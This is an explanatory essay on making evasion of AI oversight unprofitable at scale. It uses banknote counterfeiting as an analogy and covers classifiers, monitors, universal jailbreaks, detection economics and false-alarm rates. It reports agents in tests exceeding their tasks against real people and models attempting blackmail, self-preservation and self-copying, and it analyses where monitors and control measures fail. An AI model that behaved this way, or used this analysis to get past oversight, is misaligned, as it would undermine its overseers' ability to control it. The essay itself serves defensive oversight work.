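# Making Evasion of AI Oversight Costly at Scale, with Evidence from Banknote Counterfeiting

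## Background on AI oversight and banknote security

AI oversight is how the people responsible for an AI system monitor, check and restrict the system and its users. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides this work into auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, overseeing it while people use it, and reconstructing incidents afterwards. After interviewing 25 experts, AISI concluded that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to erode.

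Korbak and colleagues (2025), who include staff of several leading AI companies, concede in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that every known method of AI oversight lets some misbehaviour through. Singapore's AI Safety Institute concluded in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) that people and automated tools can still consistently get past the protections on leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly raised the effort this takes. The UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the AI Security Institute's testers got past the protections of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a fortyfold increase.

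Whether that counts as progress depends on what oversight is for. The attacks took a very different number of hours, but there was no change in whether the systems were eventually defeated. If some evasion will always succeed, the designers of oversight could aim to make it so slow, expensive and hard to repeat that nobody can keep it up on a large scale. Governments have long protected paper money using much the same reasoning.

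### What developers watch

When a user types a request into a chatbot, a classifier (a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden) may scan it before it reaches the model. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and a second classifier may scan the model's answer. The developer can also monitor how an account is used over time and ban it. These are all safeguards, meaning measures that prevent or detect misuse of an AI system.

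The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) identifies a weakness in each safeguard it reviews. Classifiers use extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. Account bans can affect safety researchers, and some forms of misuse are hard to detect from a user's conversation logs. The usual response is to combine several safeguards so that one might catch what another misses.

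An AI agent uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for instance by editing files, browsing the web or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human supervision. Overseers therefore now need to watch its actions as well as the requests it receives and the answers it gives. Monitoring here means inspecting a system while it runs to catch problems, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists as mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

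Other models now do much of this monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes as common the practice of having one language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before acting), or both. If the monitor flags an action, the system can block it before it causes harm or pass it to a person. Some developers also monitor the model's internal computations and the messages that agents send to one another.

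Humans still review AI systems, but only to a limited extent. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a chat service with millions of users moves too quickly for a person to approve each answer, and reviewers tend to trust automated systems more than they should. The shift away from human review has gone further inside AI companies, where AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

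The number of agents makes this more pressing. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their employers were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. As *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes, the survey records what 1,719 people said about their own workplaces and is not a count of firms. But if agents act all day in thousands of companies, a monitor that misses only a tiny share of forbidden acts will still miss a great many.

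All of these checks depend on the model running on computers that its developer or host controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Users of these open-weight models can remove the safeguards and run the models unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Two kinds of evader

Evasion means getting a forbidden act past oversight, and the evader can be a person or the AI system itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction by separating misuse from misalignment. In misuse, a person wants something harmful from the model, and the developer has to keep dangerous capabilities out of that person's reach. A misaligned model tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend, so the developer has to guard against the model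 itself.

AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents it was testing for hacking skills that year went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

Working to defeat a monitor is more serious than exceeding a task. Evidence of the more serious behaviour has built up in controlled experiments. Singapore AISI records that models in these experiments have, under specific circumstances, attempted blackmail and tried to preserve themselves or copy themselves elsewhere. The experiments don't show how often a model would do any of this in ordinary use, and their results are harder to trust because models can now often tell when they are being tested.

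AI control exists because such a model is possible. Designers of control measures assume that the model may be working against them and try to build oversight that works anyway. The term is broader in general engineering, where control means regulating a running system, often through feedback, so that it does what its operators want. Google DeepMind treats AI control as a second line of defence, after training a model to share its developers' aims. If that training fails, monitoring and limits on access can still reduce the harm. The second line is worth having because, as Taylor and colleagues put it, developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

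### How a currency protects its notes

Since the 1860s, the US government has tried to deter counterfeiters by using printing methods that few people outside government could obtain. It has never produced a note that nobody could imitate. In *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, wrote that a counterfeiter with enough time and effort can imitate any combination of features. It added that the imitation need not be very accurate, since most people barely glance at their money. It said the goal should be to make the whole job so time-consuming that the counterfeiter gives up.

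That is very close to the aim that AI developers might adopt, which is the first reason to look at banknotes. The second is that counterfeiters adapt, as evaders of AI oversight do. The United States put a security thread into its $100 notes from the 1990 series onwards, and within eighteen months someone had spent a note with an imitation thread. The Council's committee advised assuming that every feature has a finite life. The third reason is that police and central banks have counted counterfeits through several changes of design, so researchers can study what happened after a defence changed, which is rarely possible yet with AI. By one estimate, there were about five counterfeits per million US notes in circulation in 2002, so an imperfect defence can evidently work quite well.

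The note itself is only one part of the defence against counterfeiting. Some of its features are there for the public. The paper has a distinctive feel, as does the slightly raised ink left by intaglio printing. Holding the note up to the light reveals a watermark and a thin strip inside the paper, and some of the ink changes colour as the note tilts. According to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a good public feature is visible, usable and known: a cashier can check it at once, in poor light and without equipment, and already has a sense of how it should look or feel. These simple checks can work surprisingly well. An experienced cash handler first caught the "supernote", a very high-quality counterfeit that the US government linked to North Korea, because it felt wrong.

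Other features are for machines. Vending machines and bank counters can test a note's magnetic ink or how its paper responds to ultraviolet light. In its 2006 study of counterfeiting threats, the National Research Council observed that machines and people mostly rely on different features. A forgery that fools a cashier may therefore still fail in a ticket machine. However, manufacturers must update their machines when the design changes, and the Council thought that an astute counterfeiter might exploit the difference between what machines and people check.

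Police work supplements the security features built into banknotes. The US Secret Service examines each counterfeit it receives for signs of how it was made and records the results in a database. Investigators can then use notes from the same source to trace the producer. This matters most against large operations, which can imitate a note's security features tolerably well but have to produce and distribute counterfeits in bulk.

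The last part is public education, because people can't check a note at the till for features they don't know about. After a campaign for the redesigned $20 note, public recognition of its features rose to 85 per cent in the United States. Education gets harder with each redesign, because the old notes stay valid and people have to know several designs at once.

### The life of a counterfeit

Suppose a criminal group wants to print a batch of counterfeit $100 notes. Counterfeiters range from teenagers with a home printer to governments, and this group is towards the upper end of that range. Its first obstacle is producing the notes. Many copiers, scanners and image programs recognise banknotes and refuse to process them, which discourages amateurs. A professional group has its own presses, but the right paper and ink are hard to obtain, and getting them often means committing further crimes.

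A group that prints thousands of notes then has to stockpile them, perhaps in a warehouse or a suitcase, though a teenager who prints two or three at a time can skip this stage. Stockpiled notes have hurt nobody yet, and they count as seized if police find them. Notes that somebody accepted before anyone discovered the fraud count as passed. Secret Service figures for the 2005 fiscal year, reproduced by the National Research Council, come to about $61 million passed and $35 million seized. Most of the total inside the United States was passed, while most of the total abroad was seized.

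So far the group has only spent money, and it earns nothing until somebody accepts a note. The public's checks matter when the group first tries to pass one. The cashier has a few seconds to check the note, probably with a queue waiting, and most people dislike accusing a customer. If a machine rejects the note, it usually returns it, so no one records the attempt and the group can try the note again.

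The counterfeiter profits once a shop accepts the note. The note may change hands several more times, but this doesn't add to the total loss, which falls on whoever is holding it when somebody notices. That person has little reason to report it, because the authorities keep the note, pay nothing for it and may ask many questions. Some people therefore throw a counterfeit away or keep it as a souvenir. Others turn it in, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, removes more when notes come back through the banking system. The Secret Service estimated that the amount of counterfeit money in circulation was up to five times what it recovered in a year.

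The Council's committee turned this life story into a simple model, which helps to show where a check does the most good. Let ρ be the value of counterfeits that criminals print in a year, c the value that police take from stockpiles, and s the share of attempts to pass a note that succeed. Holders try to spend each circulating counterfeit θ times a year, and banks remove such notes at a yearly rate β. If a failed attempt takes the note out of circulation, the amount in circulation, y, settles where what enters equals what leaves:

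y = s(ρ − c) / (β + θ(1 − s))

The success rate s appears twice, since a lower s means that fewer notes enter circulation and that those already there come out sooner. The committee compared two hypothetical features. One is easy to imitate but easy to check, and it deters only 10 per cent of production but stops 90 per cent of attempts to pass a note. The other is hard to imitate and hard to check, and it deters 90 per cent of production but stops only 10 per cent of attempts. The two features tie on a simple score that adds the share of production still going ahead to the share of passing attempts that succeed. But with θ at 50, β at 10 and police seizing the same share of production in each case, the feature that is hard to check leaves more than three times as much counterfeit money in circulation. The committee meant this as an illustration and warned against basing policy on it, partly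 because many of the quantities were unknown and s in particular is hard to measure outside an experiment.

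## What it means to make evasion costly at scale

The National Research Council's committee compared its two hypothetical features by how much counterfeit money each would leave in circulation. Oversight of an AI system can likewise aim to keep the total harm from all evasion below some tolerable level. Total harm over a year is the number of campaigns evaders start, times the successes per campaign, times the harm per success. A safeguard that reduces any of these numbers helps, even if a determined person can still get past it.

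In his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. His answer was generally more than zero. He looked for the policy that minimized the total of the damage from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Past some point, preventing one more offence costs more than the damage it would do. AI oversight has similar downsides, including the computing power that classifiers use and the legitimate requests they wrongly block.

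Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this thinking to language models. Researchers usually test a model's safeguards by counting how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. If the test allows ten tries, both count as complete failures. In older branches of computer security, engineers measure a system's work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to raise that effort until it deters realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, took a similar view of the company's safeguards in MIT Technology Review's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), saying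 that enough effort "deters a lot of people".

### Prevention, deterrence, delay and identification

Making evasion costly at scale is easy to confuse with four better-known aims. Prevention makes an attempt fail, as when a copier will not copy a banknote. Deterrence leaves the attempt possible but persuades people not to make it. Delay makes evasion slower, which helps if the evader's time is valuable or if someone uses the extra time to respond. Identification finds the culprit afterwards.

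A developer can use all four to make evasion costly, and they often overlap. Schneier (2005), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*, discusses the LoJack, a $695 radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars. It doesn't stop a thief from driving the car away, but it silently summons the police after the theft. A visible steering lock may only send the thief to the next car. No sticker shows which cars have a LoJack, however, so a tool for identifying thieves also deters them by making any car riskier to steal.

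Safeguards on one AI model can likewise shift harm to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated that finding a reliable way around the safeguards cost under $300 for two leading models. For two others, FAR.AI's testers found none for less than about $14,000. Some people who give up on a well-guarded model will presumably try a cheaper target. A developer that measures only the misuse of its own model will then overestimate how much harm it has prevented.

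### What an evader pays

Evaders face three kinds of cost. Before the first attempt there is a set-up cost, F, which for a counterfeiter includes the press, paper and ink, and for someone misusing an AI system is mostly the work of finding a way past the safeguards. Each attempt then has its own cost, c, such as a trip to a shop with a false note, or the computing power and account fees for another request. Evaders who are caught also suffer a loss, L, which might be a prison sentence, a confiscated stockpile or a banned account.

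As a campaign grows, the set-up cost is spread over more attempts, but the cost of making each attempt may not fall at all. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this difference to explain why most internet users escape most attacks. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, as with bulk phishing email. The cost of a non-scalable, or targeted, attack grows in proportion to the number of people attacked, as when a criminal researches each recipient before writing.

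A mass attack reaches far more people than a targeted one for the same money. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same money, a criminal who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people. Personal attention does improve the success rate, which rose from 16 per cent with generic phishing emails to 72 per cent with targeted ones in one experiment that Herley cites. But this 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up for the difference in reach, which is a factor of nearly a million. The targeted attacker therefore has to look for unusually valuable victims and ignore almost everyone else.

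This suggests defending against scalable attacks by making the evader do or pay something new each time. A charge of one cent per email would have cost the spammers $3.5 million. Herley mentions such a charge as an existing proposal against spam and suggests looking for equivalents elsewhere. Decoys can also help by making good targets harder to find. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one attack in twenty to succeed, the criminal must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. Fake bank accounts that look real but waste an attacker's effort make this search even harder.

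The bottleneck may also come after the attack itself. Criminals can steal bank passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thieves therefore need accomplices to accept the money and send it on by an irreversible method, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Counterfeiting has a similar bottleneck, since somebody has to pass the notes in shops.

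The attacker cares about the average return over all attempts, including failures. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose account can be accessed with their dog's name. An attacker who knows the name might empty that account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

### The break-even condition

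A simple model combines these costs. Suppose an evader pays F to set up a campaign and then c for each attempt. A check catches each attempt with probability d, the detection rate. If the check misses the attempt, the evader gains G and tries again. If it catches the attempt, the evader loses L and the campaign ends.

On average the campaign lasts 1/d attempts, and only the last one fails. The expected number of successes before the first detection is therefore

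(1 − d) / d

which is 99 at a detection rate of 1 per cent, 9 at 10 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. Going from 1 to 10 per cent thus removes 90 expected successes, while going from 10 to 50 per cent removes only eight more. The weakest checks have the most to gain from a small improvement.

To find the expected profit, take the average result of one attempt, multiply it by the expected number of attempts and subtract the set-up cost:

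V = [(1 − d)G − c − dL] / d − F

The campaign pays only if V is above zero, which is the same as

(1 − d)G − c > d(L + F)

The left side is the average gain from an attempt after paying for it. The right side is the average loss from detection. It includes F because an evader whose campaign has ended must pay for a new set-up before starting again. Solving for d gives the break-even detection rate, above which the campaign isn't worth starting:

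d* = (G − c) / (G + L + F)

If each success gains 100, each attempt costs 10, getting caught costs 500 and set-up costs 1,000, the break-even detection rate is 90/1,600, or about 5.6 per cent. A check that misses 94 per cent of attempts can therefore make the whole campaign unprofitable.

The break-even rate depends heavily on how much the evader stands to gain. If each success is worth 10,000 and nothing else changes, it rises to about 87 per cent. Even then, the first attempt succeeds 13 per cent of the time.

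| Detection rate | Expected successes before first detection | Expected profit if G = 100 | Expected profit if G = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 7,400 | 987,500 |
| 5% | 19 | 200 | 188,300 |
| 10% | 9 | −700 | 88,400 |
| 50% | 1 | −1,420 | 8,480 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −1,500 | −400 |

A defender can also raise the evader's costs without changing the check. In the cheaper example, doubling the set-up cost lowers the break-even rate from 5.6 to 3.5 per cent. Raising the cost per attempt from 10 to 50 lowers it to 3.1 per cent. If an attempt costs as much as a success brings in, the campaign loses money even with no detection. Where competition has pushed counterfeiters' profits close to zero, even a small increase in costs might make counterfeiting unprofitable.

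G is the evader's gain, which may have little to do with the harm to everyone else. Someone who would cause a million dollars of damage for a profit of $100 is much easier to discourage than one would expect from the damage. The break-even rate also applies only to a person who has not started yet. Once the evader has spent F, further attempts are profitable as long as (1 − d)G − c exceeds dL. In the cheaper example this holds up to a detection rate of 15 per cent, so a check that catches 10 per cent of attempts would keep newcomers out but would not stop a counterfeiter who already owned a press.

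### Reusable evasions

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, developed a closely related model for computer crime. Their thief knows a secret flaw in a widely used program and exploits it to rob one organisation after another. Each theft carries some risk that defenders will notice how the thief got in and that the manufacturer will repair the flaw. If all the targets are alike, the flaw is worth

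(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × fine) / chance of exposure

Doubling the chance of exposure halves the value of the flaw, even if the police get no better at catching the thief. The formula also treats exposure separately from failure, because a theft can succeed and still reveal the method. A monitor that notices an evasion too late to stop it can therefore still prevent later ones.

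The thief's secret flaw is a reusable evasion, a method that is hard to find but easy to reuse or pass on. For AI systems, the best-known kind is the universal jailbreak, which Davies compares to a recipe in *State of Jailbreaks*. It works across many requests, so a person can use it to get help with a long harmful project, and anyone who learns it can do the same. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that the stricter safeguards it introduced for its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025 focused on preventing extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Limiting universal jailbreaks was part of that aim.

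These methods can make a high set-up cost almost useless as a barrier. Suppose again that a success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 10, but that an evader who gets caught loses only an account worth 20. With a set-up cost of 1,000, the break-even detection rate is 8 per cent. If the person who found the method posts it online, the set-up cost falls to zero for everyone who reads the post, and their break-even rate is 75 per cent. Even a method that cost $14,000 to find would cost only $1.40 per person if 10,000 people split the cost. A measured set-up cost therefore shows how hard it is to be the first evader, but a developer also needs to know how easily others could follow.

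The defender's best response is to disable the method for everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Fixing a jailbreak takes it away from everyone who uses it, and someone has to spend F again to find another, whereas banning an account makes only one evader lose L.

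Sharing also makes a method easier to discover. If each use has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the method will last about 100 uses on average, whether one person makes them all or a hundred people make one each. Discovery limits the method's use only if the developer responds quickly. Schechter and Smith also consider thieves who automate their attack and hit many targets before anyone can repair the flaw. The repair then comes too late, but the added risk from each target still restrains them. If each target holds the same amount and adds one percentage point to the chance of losing all the loot, a thief does best by attacking about fifty.

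For AI oversight, this makes response time as important as the detection rate. A monitor might flag a new evasion method on its first use, but if the fix takes a month, evaders can keep using the method until then. Developers of open-weight models can't impose a fix at all.

### Certainty and severity

The break-even condition treats evasion as a decision about costs and benefits, an approach that Becker made standard in the economics of crime. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker recalled running late for a student's examination at Columbia University. He weighed the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a car park, left his car illegally on the street, and did not get a ticket.

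In Becker's theory, a person commits an offence if its expected benefit, after allowing for punishment, exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The state can raise the probability of conviction or the severity of punishment. If offenders cared only about the product of the two, the cheapest policy would be to convict very few people and punish them very severely, because policing and trials cost money. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries combined harsh sentences with low conviction rates in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An AI developer might find a similar policy attractive, threatening lawsuits while spending little on monitoring.

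The evidence on crime suggests that this would work badly. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial, the threat of a short and nearly certain spell in jail was a powerful way to get people to pay overdue fines. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group who did not face the threat, although the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. The other three studies found no deterrent effect from longer sentences for gun crime or from the harsher penalties that begin when a young person legally becomes an adult.

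Studies of policing found larger and more consistent effects. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling police patrols in the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He limits this conclusion to apprehension because there is little evidence about the later steps of prosecution, conviction and sentencing. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) adds that severity matters less partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

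The break-even model gives another reason. In the cheaper example, at a detection rate of 2 per cent, the evader expects a profit of 2,900. Doubling the loss when caught reduces this to 2,400. Doubling the detection rate reduces it to 650, because the evader is caught sooner and has fewer successes to cover the set-up cost. Severity still has some effect, and Nagin notes that being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. Cambridge University Press's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) argues more broadly that most research overlooks how the certainty, severity and speed of punishment interact.

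Researchers disagree more about the speed of punishment. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2025) ranks it between certainty and severity. Nagin considers its effect unclear even in theory, since a person facing prison may prefer to get it over with. In AI oversight, though, speed matters even if it deters nobody, because a quick response leaves less time to reuse an evasion method.

These findings may not fully apply to AI, because most of the policing studies concern crimes that officers can see. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Misuse of an AI system is probably more like fraud than robbery. Nagin also believes that police deter crime mainly by being visibly present, which prevents offences without any arrests. If the same is true of AI oversight, the number of accounts a developer bans is a poor measure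 of how much misuse it deters.

### What the condition assumes

The model assumes that attempts are independent, with the same chance of detection each time. Suppose instead that half of all evasion methods always get past a check and the other half never do. The average detection rate is 50 per cent, so the formula predicts one success per campaign. But half the evaders would fail on their first attempt, and the rest could continue indefinitely. The assumption also fails if evaders learn from failed attempts, because the detection rate then falls during the campaign.

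The condition also requires an evader who weighs costs. Herley restricts his argument to criminals who want money, and Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists benefit from the damage itself and may feel they have little to lose if caught. Even evaders who weigh costs act on the detection rate they expect, which may be far from the true one. If a single success could be catastrophic, making the campaign unprofitable does not give enough protection.

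Finally, detection has to end the campaign. If a ticket machine returns a rejected counterfeit, the counterfeiter has lost only the time spent on the attempt and can try again. If each success is worth 100 and each attempt costs 10, a long campaign against such machines remains profitable until they reject about 90 per cent of attempts. A machine that kept the note would also cost the counterfeiter the money spent making it, but the counterfeiter could still return with another.

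## Detection rates and false alarms

The break-even condition accounts only for a check's detection rate. A useful check also needs a low false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags. A ticket machine that rejected every banknote would catch every counterfeit, but it would also reject every genuine note. Central banks have measured both rates for people handling cash, and AI developers have begun to publish figures for their classifiers.

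### Sorting 200 notes

In 2014 and 2015, the Dutch and German central banks tested how well 250 consumers and 261 cashiers could pick out counterfeit euros by hand (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016, *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?*). Each participant sorted 200 notes, half €20 and half €50. Twenty of the notes were counterfeits taken from circulation, which the researchers considered fairly deceptive. Participants worked through five stacks of 40 with no time limit, and knew that every stack contained at least one counterfeit.

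| | Consumers | Cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits caught, out of 20 | 15.8 | 17.6 |
| Detection rate | 79% | 88% |
| Genuine notes wrongly rejected, out of 180 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of rejected notes that were counterfeit | 51% | 67% |

The false-alarm rate across both groups was 6.5 per cent. It was 14.7 per cent for genuine notes that looked brand new, apparently because new notes feel different. About 7 per cent of consumers checked the signature, which isn't a security feature, and many of them became confused because each note carried the signature of one of three European Central Bank presidents.

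Detection rates varied a lot around the average. Colour copies of the €20 note were easy to spot, but participants caught fewer than 80 per cent of two kinds of printed €50 note, so a counterfeiter with a good press faces a below-average detection rate. Rates also varied with age. A 25-year-old consumer would catch an estimated 89 per cent of the fakes and a 65-year-old about 72 per cent. Practice helped everyone, and by the fifth stack the detection rate was 19 percentage points higher than in the first and false alarms had fallen.

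The central banks mainly wanted to know whether clean notes make counterfeits easier to spot, since some of them destroy worn notes partly for that reason. Half the participants received sets of notes that were, on average, less than half as dirty as the others. Cashiers with clean sets caught 0.87 more fakes out of 20, a gain of 4.4 percentage points, while consumers showed no statistically significant improvement. False-alarm rates were also 1.5 percentage points higher in the clean sets.

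Psychologists would describe this as a change in bias (the general readiness to call a note fake) without a change in sensitivity (the ability to tell real and counterfeit notes apart). Any small oddity stands out among clean notes, so people became more suspicious of all the notes but no better at telling which ones were counterfeit. Anyone can raise their detection rate by being more suspicious, but they need better information or more skill to raise it without more false alarms.

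### One second to look and feel

Few shoppers look at a banknote for long, so the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), later tested how well people can spot counterfeits at a glance. In the first experiment, van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020), in *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, showed pictures of 60 notes, 20 of them fake, to 63 members of the public and 14 central-bank experts. Each picture appeared for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In the second experiment, 30 members of the public and 10 experts handled physical notes, either blindfolded or with their eyes open, for about one second in some rounds and up to ten in others.

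The researchers measured sensitivity with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, a score of 1.25 is reasonably good, and the highest possible score in this study was 3.92.

The public scored about 0.86 after looking at a picture for half a second, although most of them thought they were guessing. Looking for longer made no reliable difference. Blindfolded participants who touched a note for about a second scored lower, at 0.58. DNB's *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020) points out that this contradicts the common belief that people can always feel a fake. Participants who could both look and feel scored about 1.8 in roughly one second and 2.4 with up to ten seconds.

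At a false-alarm rate of 6.5 per cent, a score of 1.8 corresponds to catching about 61 per cent of counterfeits, and 2.4 to about 81 per cent. These figures are rough because only 15 members of the public took part in the look-and-feel rounds. Even so, a very quick check seems to achieve most of what a careful one does.

### Why shops catch fewer

These experiments almost certainly overstate how many counterfeits people catch in everyday life, because the participants knew they were looking for fakes and most people receiving change are not looking. In a Dutch survey cited by van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 70 per cent of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a banknote in the previous five years.

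Fakes were also far more common in the experiments than in a shop. One note in ten was counterfeit in the sorting test, and one in three in the later test. People are worse at finding things they rarely encounter. In a visual-search experiment by the psychologists Wolfe and Van Wert, observers' miss rate was more than four times as high when 1 per cent of the images contained a target as when half of them did.

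*Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021) showed 422 Dutch people pictures of notes for one second each and told them before each round that a third, half or two-thirds of the notes would be fake. Although the true share was always half, people caught more fakes when they expected more. They also seemed readier to reject genuine notes, though the evidence for this was weaker, and their ability to tell fake notes from genuine ones did not reliably change.

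The same researchers suggest that central banks might make counterfeits less rare by deliberately releasing some and rewarding people who report them, although this would raise legal problems. An AI developer could do something similar more easily, by adding staged violations to the cases its human reviewers see. This would keep the reviewers alert and measure how often they miss violations.

### One fake in 5,900 flags

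The rarity of counterfeits causes a second problem, which would remain even if people checked every note as well as they did in the experiments. Suppose that 14 of every million notes are fake. That is a recent yearly count of counterfeit euros found per million genuine notes, which may differ from the share in circulation at any moment, so it serves here only as an illustration. With the consumers' detection rate of 79 per cent and the overall false-alarm rate of 6.5 per cent, a million notes produce

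- 14 × 0.79 ≈ 11 true flags
- 999,986 × 0.065 ≈ 65,000 false flags

Only about one flagged note in 5,900 is counterfeit, compared with more than half of those that participants rejected in the sorting test. The people and their error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of counterfeits, known as the base rate.

More generally, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

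pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, this is close to pd/f. Catching every fake would improve the result only from one in 5,900 to one in 4,600, because d was already high. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would improve it to about one in 590.

A cashier handles about 120 notes a day and sees a counterfeit roughly once in 600 working days. At the tested cashiers' false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent, he or she would wrongly reject about six genuine notes a day. Few customers or employers would put up with that, so a cashier in a real shop has to be much less suspicious than one in an experiment and will miss more fakes as a result.

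The d′ formula gives a rough idea of how many more. The cashiers' average results in the sorting test correspond to a score of about 2.8. If their sensitivity stayed the same and they merely became less suspicious, their results would change as follows:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False flags per million notes | Flags per counterfeit caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 88% | 48,000 | 3,900 |
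| 1% | 70% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1,000 | 180 |
| 0.01% | 19% | 100 | 39 |

The formula assumes that genuine and counterfeit notes follow bell curves of equal width, an assumption that becomes less reliable at very low false-alarm rates. But the table shows why a low detection rate in shops need not mean that cashiers are careless. Even a low rate may make a counterfeiting campaign unprofitable. In the earlier example, the break-even rate was 5.6 per cent, so catching 19 per cent of attempts would be enough, provided that detection ended the campaign.

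### Monitoring AI traffic

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers that block harmful requests to an AI system. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested such classifiers on 5,000 ordinary conversations with its Claude models. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. According to Anthropic's announcement of the same name, this increase was not statistically significant, and the model with classifiers refused over 95 per cent of attempts to get past its safeguards in an automated test.

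A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that an improved system refused 0.05 per cent of real queries. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so the false-alarm rate may have been slightly lower. The earlier figure counts conversations rather than queries, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but both are far below the false-alarm rates of people sorting banknotes.

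Suppose that 14 in every million requests are forbidden and that the system catches 95 per cent of them, or about 13. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent, it also flags 3,800 innocent requests, so about one flag in 290 is correct. At 0.05 per cent, it flags 500 innocent requests, and about one flag in 39 is correct. The real proportion of forbidden requests will vary with the service and the kind of misuse. The 95 per cent, like the cashiers' 88 per cent, comes from a test, and real evaders may use methods that the test did not include.

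### Review capacity sets the threshold

Most classifiers give each request a score, and the system flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. If the system blocks flagged requests automatically, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many wrongful refusals users will tolerate. It is limited by the number of available reviewers if a person must check each flag.

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent would produce 50,000 false flags a day. If reviewers can examine only 1,000, the developer has to lower the rate to about 0.001 per cent or leave most flags unread. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also lowers the detection rate. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a check that catches 95 per cent of forbidden requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent would catch only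 about half at 0.001 per cent. Catching half would still ruin many campaigns that need a long run of successes, but not one that needs only a single success.

Developers can also make better use of the same reviewers by having them examine accounts instead of single requests. Suppose a check catches 10 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of innocent ones, and reviewers examine any account with at least three flags in 100 requests. If the errors are independent, about one honest account in 50,000 will reach three flags, while an account that makes 100 forbidden requests will reach three flags more than 99 per cent of the time. A check that misses most single attempts can therefore still be very good at finding large-scale misuse.

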